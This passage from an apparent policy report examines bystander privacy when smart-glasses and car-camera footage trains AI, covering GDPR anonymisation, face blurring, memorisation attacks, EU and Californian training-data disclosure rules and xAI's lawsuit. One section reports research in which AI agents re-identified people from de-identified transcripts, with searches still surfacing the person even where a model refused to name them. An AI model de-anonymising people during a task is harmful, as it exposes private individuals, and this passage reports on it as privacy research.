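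Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). That removed the workers who had spoken out, but the review of recordings may have continued.

Regulators have moved slowly. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office called the claims "concerning" and said it would write to Meta, but refused a request to see the correspondence (ICO, *IC-487988-F4L7*, 2026). On 31 March, Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation and promised to publish the findings (Tongola, *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses*, 2026). The investigation followed a complaint from a rights group that asked whether the people recorded had agreed to the footage being used to train AI (TechCabal, *Kenyan rights group wants Meta’s smart glasses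 footage investigated*).

Wearers of Meta's glasses sued the company in a federal court in California in March. Their lawyers amended the complaint on 31 August to add people who had never bought or worn the glasses. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) quotes the complaint's central argument that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". Meta disputes the allegations, and the court has not ruled on them.

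Bystanders need different legal arguments from customers in American courts. Customers can argue that Meta broke its promises, but it made none to strangers. Wiretapping claims do not depend on a promise. A complaint described by Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, combines them with claims that the product is defective. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, so a stranger's voice may have more protection there than a stranger's face. California's privacy law also covers residents who bought nothing, but like Article 11 of the GDPR, it does not require a company to re-identify data to answer a request.

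### Do people notice the recording light?

Meta's glasses show a white light while the camera records, and Meta says the camera will not record if someone covers the light. Hamburg's investigators took apart a first-generation pair and found the light hard to notice. They concluded that people may lawfully use the glasses only in exceptional cases (Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*).

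Informal evidence also suggests that people often miss the recording light. According to Pixel Envy, Brian X. Chen of The New York Times took 200 photos and videos in public and saw nobody look at the light. That was one reporter, and some people may have noticed without reacting. In *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos by people who use such devices, wearers of Meta's glasses described the light as too subtle in daylight. Some also said that people expect a red light, not a white one.

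In the largest of these studies, *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in mainland China. They showed everyone where the light is and what it means, then described six scenes, from a street to a gym. Even with that explanation, only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers thought the light was sufficient. Bystanders complained that it was small, invisible in bright surroundings, easy to cover, and meaningless to people unfamiliar with the glasses.

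When the researchers asked how else the glasses should alert people, 71.7% of bystanders chose a sound and 41.3% a message on their phones. Wearers preferred to tell people themselves (59.7%). Depending on the scene, 52% to 80% of bystanders said they would avoid the camera, and 26% to 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. The two groups disagreed most about sharing the footage and asking for consent beforehand, which are the points that matter most for AI training.

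The survey measured what people said they would do in imagined situations, and more than 80% of participants had a degree, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. It also did not test whether people notice the light in real life. Participants had just learned where to look, so other people are probably less likely to notice it.

People who wear camera glasses have reasons not to want a more noticeable recording indicator. *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024) is a diary study of 15 people who wore camera glasses for two weeks. They wanted the indicator to be conspicuous so that it would inform others, but also discreet so that it would not draw attention to them.

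### Signs, lights and automatic blurring

A sign or light can warn passers-by that a camera is recording, but not whether the footage will train a lane detector, a chatbot or no model at all. Signs suit a small fleet of test cars, whose owner can print a web address on the doors, and the lack of signs was one of the faults in the Volkswagen case. They would achieve little on millions of customers' cars, because people cannot avoid every car in a city. The EDPB wants smart glasses to have bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs that are hard to ignore.

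China's rules on car data, in force since October 2021, put the burden on companies to protect people recorded outside the car. If a company collects their personal information for driving safety and cannot get consent, it must anonymise the information before sending it out of the car, by deleting frames that identify people or by obscuring faces. The rules also classify outside video containing faces or number plates as "important data", which a company may send abroad only after a security assessment.

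The Chinese approach suits bystanders better than any notice, because they don't have to see, know or do anything, and the protection applies before a sister company could ask for the clip. It still depends on how well blurring works, and it covers cars but not smart glasses. The balancing test in EU law can lead to the same result, but no EU rule states this explicitly for cars.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue a company that scans their face geometry without written consent, with damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a deliberate one. The act excludes ordinary photographs, so storing the clinic clip would not violate it, but extracting a face template from the clip without written consent would.

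In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law because the company had analysed his face in friends' photos. The appeals court accepted that the law also protects people who are not customers. He still lost, because the numbers Facebook had calculated from his face could not identify him. A lab that trains a video model on unblurred faces would probably use the same defence.

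### Letting bystanders opt out by signal

Researchers have also tried to give bystanders a way to refuse on the spot. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) describes a system that blurs a person's face on the camera device itself when that person signals with a hand swipe across the face, a flashing light on a badge, or a radio tag. The device checks that the signal comes from the same distance as the face, so that one person cannot signal for another. The researchers tested it on a smartphone, with 20 trials in each condition for a single bystander.

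| Test | Hand swipe | Light badge | Radio tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, 3 metres | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Walking, 3 metres | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Standing, 10 metres | Does not work | 85% | 95% |
| Standing, 10 metres, bright sun | Does not work | 65% | Not tested; light has no effect |
| Typical delay | 0.2 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 2 seconds |

With six people moving about, the share of trials in which the system responded correctly fell to between 82% and 90%, and the swipe system changed someone's setting by mistake in about 9% of trials. The phone could not process eight or more faces fast enough.

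These results are good enough for a conversation with someone wearing glasses, but a passing car is harder. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so it would pass the woman before the radio tag had finished. A carmaker could partly solve this by blurring her face later, since the car stores a clip before uploading it, but the car would still need to receive her signal.

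Even an opt-out signal that worked perfectly would protect only people who carry it, and only from makers that choose to obey it. A child could not reasonably operate one. Wang and colleagues asked ten pairs of researchers and experienced users to rate twelve privacy tools, and found that such tools give bystanders power by making them defend themselves. A system that recognised only people who had opted in would reverse that burden.

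Bystanders' voices are even harder to protect. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research survey, describes a microphone that records only while the wearer speaks. The microphone still picks up anyone who talks at the same time.

### "They were in a public place"

The makers' strongest argument is that anyone may look at a street. Newspapers print photographs of crowds, tourists film each other, and in the United States people generally cannot sue someone for photographing them in public. On this view, a clip that a customer's car records on the street for training shows only what a passer-by could have seen, and recordings from private rooms are more alarming.

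Each person's exposure may also be slight. Suppose a commuter passes 500 moving cars a day, and one in a hundred of those cars uploads a 30-second clip every week. If each of the uploading cars drives seven hours a week, its clip covers about 0.12% of that time. The commuter would then appear in about two clips a year, for a few seconds each, without a name attached.

European law has long distinguished between being seen and being recorded. In *Peck v. United Kingdom* (2003), a council gave the media street-camera footage of a man in severe distress. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life because the broadcast exposed him far more than being seen by passers-by would have. American law has moved a little in the same direction. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record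 of someone's phone locations, even though others could have seen many of those movements. That ruling restricts the government, not companies.

A passer-by would forget the woman, but an archive of 120 million clips keeps the footage of her and lets software search for everyone who stood outside a clinic. The commuter's two clips a year are only an average, and cars on clinic streets film the same patients and staff repeatedly. The public-place argument therefore supports filming the road, and perhaps training a lane detector on the footage, much better than it supports keeping footage of recognisable people in an archive for a general model.

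## Does removing faces and account numbers solve the problem?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. If the carmaker could make the clip from the clinic street truly anonymous, it could keep the clip indefinitely, and its sister company could train any model on it. Neither company would need a legal basis, a compatible purpose or a way for people to object. The Data Act would still limit what the carmaker did with the clip, but those limits protect the car's user, not people in the street. Companies therefore have a strong reason to call their data anonymous.

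Anonymising the data is still subject to the GDPR, because the company starts with personal data. Under the EDPB's July draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), anonymisation needs a legal basis like any other processing. The board took comments on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

### What "anonymous" can mean

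The weakest treatment is unlinking, where the maker removes the account number, the vehicle identification number (VIN) and anything else that connects a clip to the car's owner. Tesla does this to fleet-learning clips and calls the result anonymous. That may be nearly true for the owner, but the woman outside the clinic is still as recognizable as before. The EDPB tells companies not to use words like "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

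Blurring software finds faces and number plates and smears the pixels. Where this works, it prevents face recognition and plate look-ups. But the person's build, clothes and companions remain visible, as do the street and often the time.

A maker can also replace a face or plate with a synthetic one, so that a model trains on normal-looking pedestrians instead of blurred ones. *Identity-Decoupled Anonymization for Visual Evidence in Multi-modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes software that alters faces under two penalties. One grows if face-recognition models still match the new face to the old one, and the other grows if the software changes traits unrelated to identity. The developer has to balance the two, because a face that keeps more of the original may also reveal more about the person's identity. The first penalty measures only what face-recognition models can match,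 so it doesn't account for other clues, such as a coat that a neighbour would recognise.

Pseudonymisation means replacing identifying details with a code and keeping the key separately. A carmaker that swaps each VIN for a random number and stores the matching table has pseudonymised its clips.

Data is anonymous only if the people who might receive it have no realistic way to identify anyone in it, and any of these techniques may fail to achieve that.

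### When is someone identifiable?

The legal test is whether information relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. Footage of someone clearly relates to them, so disputes about clips are mostly about whether the person is identifiable.

Under the EDPB's draft, a person can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In the board's example, a street camera shows many people in black suits and many people walking dogs. If only one person in a suit is walking a dog, that description identifies them on that street. A woman leaving a clinic with a small child may be just as easy to pick out.

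Under the GDPR's preamble, an assessment of whether data is anonymous must cover all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, by the company or by someone else. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and foreseeable developments. The risk of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice, for example because identification would take disproportionate effort or because the law prohibits it.

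The EDPB cautions companies against arguing that nobody would want to identify the people in the data, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. It also does not treat a ban in a contract as equivalent to a ban in law, because the parties can revise or ignore the contract. If a company handles a dataset as a whole, the dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. A carmaker with 120 million clips therefore has to consider the risk to the most recognisable people in them, not the average pedestrian.

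### A number that identifies some people to some companies

The CJEU applied this test to VINs in November 2023, in case C-319/22. A German association of car-parts traders wanted the truck maker Scania to give independent businesses easier electronic access to repair information. One question was whether the law justified Scania in disclosing VINs.

The court held that a VIN is not personal in itself, because it describes a vehicle. It becomes personal for anyone who reasonably has the means to link it to a person. The registration certificate, for instance, shows the number next to the holder's name and address. The court left the German judges to decide whether the traders could make that link. If they could, the VINs would be personal data for them and, indirectly, for Scania when it made the numbers available.

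Anyone with access to the vehicle register can use a number plate in a clip to identify the person the car is registered to. A carmaker that plans to share clips therefore has to consider whether the recipient could identify people from them, as well as whether it could do so itself.

### Data that only the sender can trace

The ruling that could help carmakers most is the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), usually called *SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had written down or converted investors' holdings in the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and gave each comment a random 33-digit code that only the agency could match to a name. It then sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

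Participants filed five complaints because the agency had not told them that Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the agency had broken its duty to inform the participants.

The CJEU held in September 2025 that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. An EU agency had sent Deloitte pseudonymised comments from participants. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither reverse the pseudonymisation nor identify the participants in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other data. The agency still had to tell participants that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty applies when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether that organisation can identify people. The court sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling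 concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which courts interpret in the same way as the GDPR.

A carmaker could rely on this by blurring the clips, removing the VINs, keeping the originals and passing the stripped copies to a lab. It could argue that if the lab cannot identify anyone, the clips are not personal data for the lab. On that argument, the lab could train a general model without needing a legal basis and would not have to answer bystanders' objections.

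The argument has several weak points. The carmaker still holds the originals, so the clips remain personal data for it. It would have to tell owners about the lab and justify sharing the clips, including under the compatibility test. The argument also requires that the lab be unable to identify people. Deloitte received written opinions about a bank valuation, but a lab would receive pictures of people and places, and it may already hold billions of web images to compare them with.

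If the lab might send the clips to others who could identify the people in them, such as labelling contractors who live nearby, the CJEU treats the data as personal for that transfer and for what the recipients do with it. If the lab and the carmaker have the same parent company, and the parent can order the carmaker to hand over the key or the originals, it is hard to say that the lab cannot undo the measures.

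Under the EDPB's reading, a lab could have lighter duties when it trains its own model on a carmaker's clips than when it only labels them for the carmaker, even though bystanders would expect the training least. When the lab labels clips on the carmaker's instructions, the board judges the data from the carmaker's position, so it remains personal. When the lab trains its own model, it acts independently, and the board judges the data from the lab's position, where it may not be personal.

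In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed writing a version of the *SRB* approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. White reported that the member states' governments would instead add standards for pseudonymisation.

### What location and driving data give away

Removing names protects location data poorly, because few people make the same journeys. In a 2013 study, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving an hour and the area around a phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of them. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) cites a later study that could single out up to 93% of people in datasets covering whole countries.

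Singling someone out means only that nobody else in the data was at those four places at those times. Finding the person's name takes outside information, such as dated social media posts. A full location track often contains clues to who the person is. The EDPB gives the example of an app user who spends every night in one residential building and every working day in one office. That track reveals the user's home and work addresses.

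Recent tests suggest that common protections do not solve the problem. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2025) examined a published, supposedly anonymous dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan. A few observations, or just a home and a workplace, were often enough to pick out one person.

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) tested a stronger protection, in which the data does not show which trips belong to the same person. The researchers regrouped trips from Berlin and Beijing using only the trips themselves and assumptions about people's daily habits. Four random points were then enough to re-identify a significant share of people's trips. The participants were a fairly uniform group, so the result may differ for other groups. Even so, deleting the random number that once linked weeks of Tesla's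 trip logs might not be enough to keep those trips apart.

A 30-second clip reveals much less about the driver than a trip log does, because it records only one place and time. But it can still reveal something sensitive about the people it shows, for example if they are at a clinic.

Driving signals are weaker evidence of identity. In a 2016 experiment, 15 people drove the same car around Seattle, and software told them apart with 100% accuracy using the car's internal sensors. But the software had trained on 90% of each person's driving and only had to choose among those 15 people.

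*A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025), which introduces a public dataset of driving signals, argues that nobody could reasonably use it to identify the drivers without a large database of drivers and their habits. The signals are also ambiguous, since sudden braking may reflect a person's style or a sensible reaction to danger. This is a good argument about strangers who download the data, but it is much weaker for a carmaker, which may hold years of signals from cars whose owners it knows.

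### How well does blurring work?

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a public training set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. CommonPool's curators had run face-detection software over the images so that the download script would blur the faces it detected by default, but users could turn the blurring off.

In the curators' own test, their software found 90.53% of faces, compared with 93.75% for Amazon's commercial detector. About a quarter of the things the curators' software marked as faces were not faces. Hong and colleagues estimated that the software had missed at least 100 million images of real faces.

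If a carmaker's 120 million clips showed an average of two recognisable faces each, a detector with the same miss rate would leave about 23 million faces unblurred. Faces in street footage, however, are more often small or turned away than faces in web photos, which makes them harder to detect but also harder to recognise.

Faces are harder to remove from video because one missed frame is enough to expose someone. If a face appeared in five frames and the detector's errors were independent, the detector would miss it in at least one frame 39% of the time. Tracking software can reduce this risk by blurring the same spot in neighbouring frames. A carmaker could also tune its detector to miss fewer faces, but it would then blur more road signs and hubcaps.

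Blurring faces seems to have little effect on a general model's performance. CommonPool's curators trained image-text matching models on blurred and unblurred versions of the dataset, and the two kinds performed similarly on the curators' benchmarks. This weakens any claim that a lab needs recognisable faces. Blurring could hurt performance more in a model that has to judge whether a pedestrian has noticed an approaching car.

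Models trained on the blurred images could still predict people's race and gender much better than chance. The curators suspected that the models were using cues outside the face, or that the blurring had missed some faces.

### Finding a person without a face

An unblurred face is now easy to trace. In 2024 two Harvard students identified strangers they met by connecting Meta's glasses to a face-search website and software that looked up personal details. Blurring the faces would have stopped that method.

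Removing faces and account numbers would not stop someone from using the rest of the picture. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* notes that software can infer sensitive locations from images. The paper is mainly about AI agents, which can plan and run a search themselves. Linking movement data to named people used to take considerable technical skill, and the paper describes agents as a way to do it at scale.

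The best measurements of such agents concern text. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interview transcripts based on public information about real people, removed the names, and asked AI models to identify the person behind each one. Some models with openly available weights identified 15–28% without searching the web. When an agent's search brought up the right person, the agent identified them more than 88% of the time.

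After the researchers masked names and places in a sample of transcripts, at least one of the models still identified the right person in 85.3% of cases. When told to respect privacy, some models named nobody, but their searches still brought up the right person in as many as 62% of transcripts. A chatbot's refusal to identify people therefore does not show that a lab's data is anonymous.

These results matter for video because labelling software turns clips into text. A caption might describe a woman in a green coat leaving a particular clinic with a boy in a wheelchair, and it would be the same if her face were blurred. But Wen and Li chose people who had public information about them. Ordinary passers-by may have too little information online for an agent to identify them, so the success rates for people in a carmaker's archive would probably be lower.

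The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification even easier. If the risk of re-identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data becomes personal again, and the company is accountable for how it uses that data from then on. A clip that is safe to share in 2026 may not be safe in 2030, when the lab may still have a copy.

### Does the trained model contain personal data?

A model trained on the clips may be anonymous even if the clips are personal data. In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) rejected the idea that such models are always anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data about anyone in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not.

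A model tuned to imitate one person's voice cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to produce that person's data. For other models, regulators should look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, how it trained the model, and which attacks it tested. A model open to the public needs to be more resistant to attack than one that only the company's staff can use. Passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks in that test. A developer without adequate records may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

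The EDPB's 2026 draft tests whether a result is about a particular person by comparing two versions of the model, one trained with that person's data and one without it. If both versions lead to the conclusion that people often leave clinics with children, that is general knowledge. If only the version trained with a woman's data describes her in a green coat on a particular street on a particular morning, that model holds information about her.

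Differential privacy, which the EDPB's opinion mentions as a safeguard, turns much the same comparison into a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds random noise during training so that

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here D and D′ are training sets that differ by one record, M(D) is the model trained on D, and S is any set of possible models. If ε is small, adding or removing one record barely changes the outcome, so the model can reveal little about that record. Small values of ε usually make the model less accurate.

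Street footage weakens the guarantee because the same person may appear in many clips. If ε is 1 for each clip, the factor is about 2.7 for someone who appears in one clip, 7.4 for a commuter who appears in two, and 485 million for a nurse who appears in 20 outside the clinic, which is effectively no protection. To protect each person instead of each clip, the developer would have to know which clips show the same person, and that would require recognising people.

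Experiments show that models sometimes reproduce their training data. Hong and colleagues cite attacks on the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen, in which a caption from the training data produced an image almost identical to the original. In the original experiment, published in 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 350,000 of the most frequently repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data. They generated 500 pictures for each caption and recovered about 100 near-copies, or roughly 0.03% of the images tested.

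That rate is low, even though the attackers knew the captions and chose images that the model had seen many times. But a model can also reproduce an image that appeared only once in its training data, as Imagen did with three of the 500 most unusual images that the researchers tried. Other researchers later recovered training images from Stable Diffusion without the captions by training the model further.

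Text models have leaked more training data. In 2023, researchers spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of it, some containing personal details. Transcripts of voice commands and support calls might therefore be riskier to train on than video, particularly when customers read out their addresses or phone numbers.

These experiments used models that are several generations old, and they cover still images and text, so their memorisation rates do not transfer directly to a model trained on video. Consecutive frames of a clip are nearly identical, which could act like repetition and make memorising more likely. Developers already sample fewer frames and remove near-duplicates to save computing power, which would counteract this effect.

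### The blurred clip

How the law would treat the clinic clip depends on what the carmaker removes and keeps. The table applies only if the blurring works.

| Treatment | Personal data for the carmaker? | Personal data for the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the link to the owner | Yes | Yes |
| Also blur faces and plates, but keep the original | Yes | Probably, if the place, the time or the woman's appearance sets her apart |
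| Blur faces and plates, delete the original, and remove time and location | Possibly not | Possibly not, but the buildings may reveal the place |
| Also mask whole bodies, house fronts and the clinic's sign | Probably not | Probably not |

The *SRB* ruling could matter for the second row. The carmaker would argue that nobody at the lab knows the woman and that finding her would take far more effort than it is worth. An opponent would answer that the lab handles the whole archive together, and that a labeller, a journalist or an AI agent could find the people shown in a few of its millions of clips. The opponent has the better case as long as captions and recognisable places remain.

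Blurring is worthwhile even when it doesn't make the data anonymous. It prevents the easiest forms of identification, and it helps the carmaker under the compatibility test and when a court weighs the carmaker's legitimate interests. It works best when done in the car, before upload, because then neither company holds the original.

The trained model is easier to defend on privacy grounds than the archive. The woman appears in one clip, nobody outside the two companies has its caption, and her face is blurred before training, so it would be very difficult to extract anything that identifies her with the methods in these experiments. The nurse who walks past the same cars every day is at greater risk, and the developer would have to test for cases like hers.

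The full treatment in the last row barely affects the lane detector, but it would deprive a general video model of the people, the buildings and much of the street life that made customers' footage attractive.

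## Can an outsider find out which products fed a model?

If nobody can extract the clinic clip from a trained model, the woman in it is safer, but she also can't learn from the model's answers whether the developer trained on it. Outsiders depend mainly on what developers publish about their training data, and EU and Californian law now require developers to publish such information. Researchers can also measure what data a car sends out, and customers can ask a maker where their data went.

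### The EU's training-content summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a provider to publish a summary of the training content for each general-purpose model it has placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025. The deadline for older models is August 2027. All summaries must use the Commission's template, which has separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and other sources.

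Section 2.4 of the template has two yes-or-no questions about user data. The first is whether the provider trained the model on people's interactions with it, such as their prompts. The second is whether it also used data from people's use of its other services or products. A provider that answers yes to the second must describe those services or products in general terms and tick the kinds of data involved, such as audio or video.

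According to the European Commission, the template requires more detail about some sources than others, to protect trade secrets. Large providers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, so many website owners can look for their own site. Car owners have no such list to check. A carmaker that built its own model could write "vehicle data" in section 2.4 whether its cars had supplied a thousand clips or 120 million.

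The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A provider that publishes no summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Grok's two summaries

Grok's developer, then called xAI, published its first summary on 8 July 2026. On 12 August, as SpacexAI, it replaced that version with *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, a further-trained version of Grok 4.5.

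SpacexAI answers yes to both questions in section 2.4. In the field for its other products, it writes only that it "may use interactions with Grok" for training, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. This hardly answers the question, because the field is about products other than the model. The template is also meant for reporting what the provider did, and "may" describes only a permission.

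Other parts of the summary are more informative. SpacexAI lists posts, images and videos from X among the training content, and says the extra data for Grok 4.6 included "anonymized Cursor workflow data". Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, so this is data about how people use a product. SpacexAI treats X posts as publicly available content and names X in the section on web crawling. It mentions neither X nor Cursor in section 2.4, which covers user data, so a reader who checked only that section would miss both.

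Neither version mentions Tesla or Starlink.

### Meta, OpenAI and Google

Meta also answers yes to both questions in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its Muse Spark model. It describes the products that supplied data as "1st party services like Facebook and Instagram". The word "like" means the list could include other products, and the document doesn't mention Meta's AI glasses.

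Recordings from the glasses could be in the training data without making that description false. Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features as a source on its general page about training data, alongside public posts. Someone who asks their glasses about a building is interacting with Meta AI, so Meta could count the recording under the first question in section 2.4, which requires no description of the device. SpacexAI could do the same with drivers' conversations with Grok in a Tesla. The template would reveal little about any product whose main link to the model is a built-in chatbot.

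Meta is also vague about quantity. The template has separate bands for images and video, but Meta combines the two and reports more than 10 trillion tokens, so a reader can't tell how much of that is video.

Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares summaries for 11 models from nine providers. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all report using all six kinds of source, including user data. The comparison has a single column for user data, so OpenAI's "yes" could refer to ChatGPT conversations alone. Google answered only three of the six source questions for Gemini 3 Pro, and Maynard rightly treats the blanks as "not stated" rather than "no". The blanks matter more than they would for a company that only runs a chatbot, because Google sells home cameras and its sister company Waymo films the streets.

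### Whose products are the "provider's"?

The AI Act defines a provider as the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Grok's provider is SpacexAI LLC. Read literally, "the provider's other services or products" means only that company's. Other companies in the SpaceX group run Starlink, and Tesla isn't in the group.

A broader reading would include every product in the group. It fits the summary's purpose, which is partly to help people use their data protection rights, and it would stop a group from keeping its products out of section 2.4 by putting the model in a separate subsidiary. Meta seems to use this reading. It names its Irish subsidiary as the provider but doesn't limit "1st party services" to that company's users, and the American parent runs Facebook and Instagram for Americans. The Commission's FAQ refers to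 "all their services and products" but doesn't discuss groups, an omission that one more sentence of guidance could fix.

On a literal reading, a sister company's data belongs in section 2.2.2, which covers private datasets from third parties. A provider has to name such a dataset there only if its use is publicly known. SpacexAI's entry describes unnamed third parties that supplied text, images, audio "and/or video" from "a diverse set of domains and contexts". Clips from Tesla's cars and footage from a stock-video library would both fit that description.

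### What silence shows

SpacexAI's silence about Tesla and Starlink is weak evidence that it did not train Grok on their customers' data. It named X and Cursor, so it discloses at least some of the products whose users supplied data. It would also risk enforcement if it knowingly published a misleading summary.

But the template may not have required SpacexAI to name either company. Its top band for video has no upper limit, so even a million hours of car footage could be included unnoticed. SpacexAI also says it keeps refining the model on new data after the June 2026 cut-off. Anything added since then would appear only in a later version of the summary. The Commission expects a new version every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference.

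A specific denial would be much stronger evidence. SpacexAI could write that it used no recordings from cars and no data about satellite internet customers, and it would be accountable if that were false. The template does not call for such a statement. Maynard also points out that every figure in these summaries is self-reported and unaudited.

### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a scoring system for these summaries, with 242 checks, 14 of them on user data. An evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights it by importance. The scores produce two grades, one for transparency (whether the provider filled in the form clearly and fully) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find, understand and act on the information).

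In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries from six leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and found none. They graded four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Transparency of the user-data section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | 100% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | 100% |
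| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | 100% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | 100% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | 0% |

The full marks for user data are less impressive than they look. According to Maynard, the four smaller developers report that they used no user data, so they had nothing to describe. Microsoft's document had no section on user data. The system has therefore not yet been used on an answer like Meta's or SpacexAI's, which would test it properly. A good grade also shows only that the provider completed the form well, because the evaluators read the published documents and couldn't inspect the training data.

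Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) sets a more demanding question in its transparency index, asking developers to name the five products or services that supplied the most usage data for training. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which predates the EU summaries, xAI scored zero on that question and on the other 19 about data. The assessors found only a privacy policy that allowed xAI to use people's input, including voice and video, to "develop and improve" its service, and they did not accept permission to use data as an answer about actual use. By that standard, "may use interactions with Grok" would also be a doubtful answer.

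### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). Developers must post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train, test and fine-tune these systems. The summary covers the data's sources and approximate size, and whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

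The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group that supports the law, notes in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that its disclosure requirement also covers the datasets' owners. In principle, this covers data from sister companies more easily than the EU template does, because it doesn't matter whose product collected the data. If Tesla gave clips to SpacexAI for training, Tesla would be their source regardless of how the two companies were related.

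In practice, companies may disclose less under the law than under the EU template. The law doesn't define "high-level", and the state's attorney general had issued no guidance when Sokhansanj wrote in January. He found OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures general, especially OpenAI's. The headings on Meta's training-data page match the law's list, and under the quantity heading Meta writes that its models generally train on "trillions of tokens".

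xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, in a case called *xAI v. Bonta*, after the attorney general. It argues first that details of its training data are trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. A company's claim depends partly on whether it could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. xAI benefits here from the law's reach back to 2022, before California had adopted it. But xAI also has to show that the law forces it to reveal something valuable, and Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty.

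xAI has since made its own argument harder. In July 2026, two months after filing its opening brief on appeal, it published the EU summary, which covers many of the same topics. It could reply that the Commission designed its template to protect trade secrets, whereas California left the level of detail open. That reply does more for xAI's separate claim that the law is unconstitutionally vague.

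The argument for secrecy is also weaker for product names than for the details of how a training set was made. A rival that learned Grok had trained on Tesla's clips would know that SpacexAI considered driving footage useful, but it still couldn't collect those clips. The car owners would learn about this use of the clips, which they have no other easy way to discover.

xAI's other main argument is that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. Courts usually accept rules that make companies disclose "purely factual and non-controversial" information. xAI replies that the law's exemptions, for example for national security systems, make it a regulation of content, and that its supporters wanted to address bias, which is controversial. Sokhansanj considers the point about exemptions weak and notes that the law does not require anyone to report on bias. xAI also wants the courts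 to limit the rule on factual disclosures to advertising or commercial offers. If it won on that point, many financial, environmental and health disclosure laws could be at risk.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on property, speech or vagueness. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit the same month. According to CAIDP's timetable, California was due to respond on 15 July and outside groups were due to file by 22 July, with a decision expected later in the year.

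### What a car's traffic reveals

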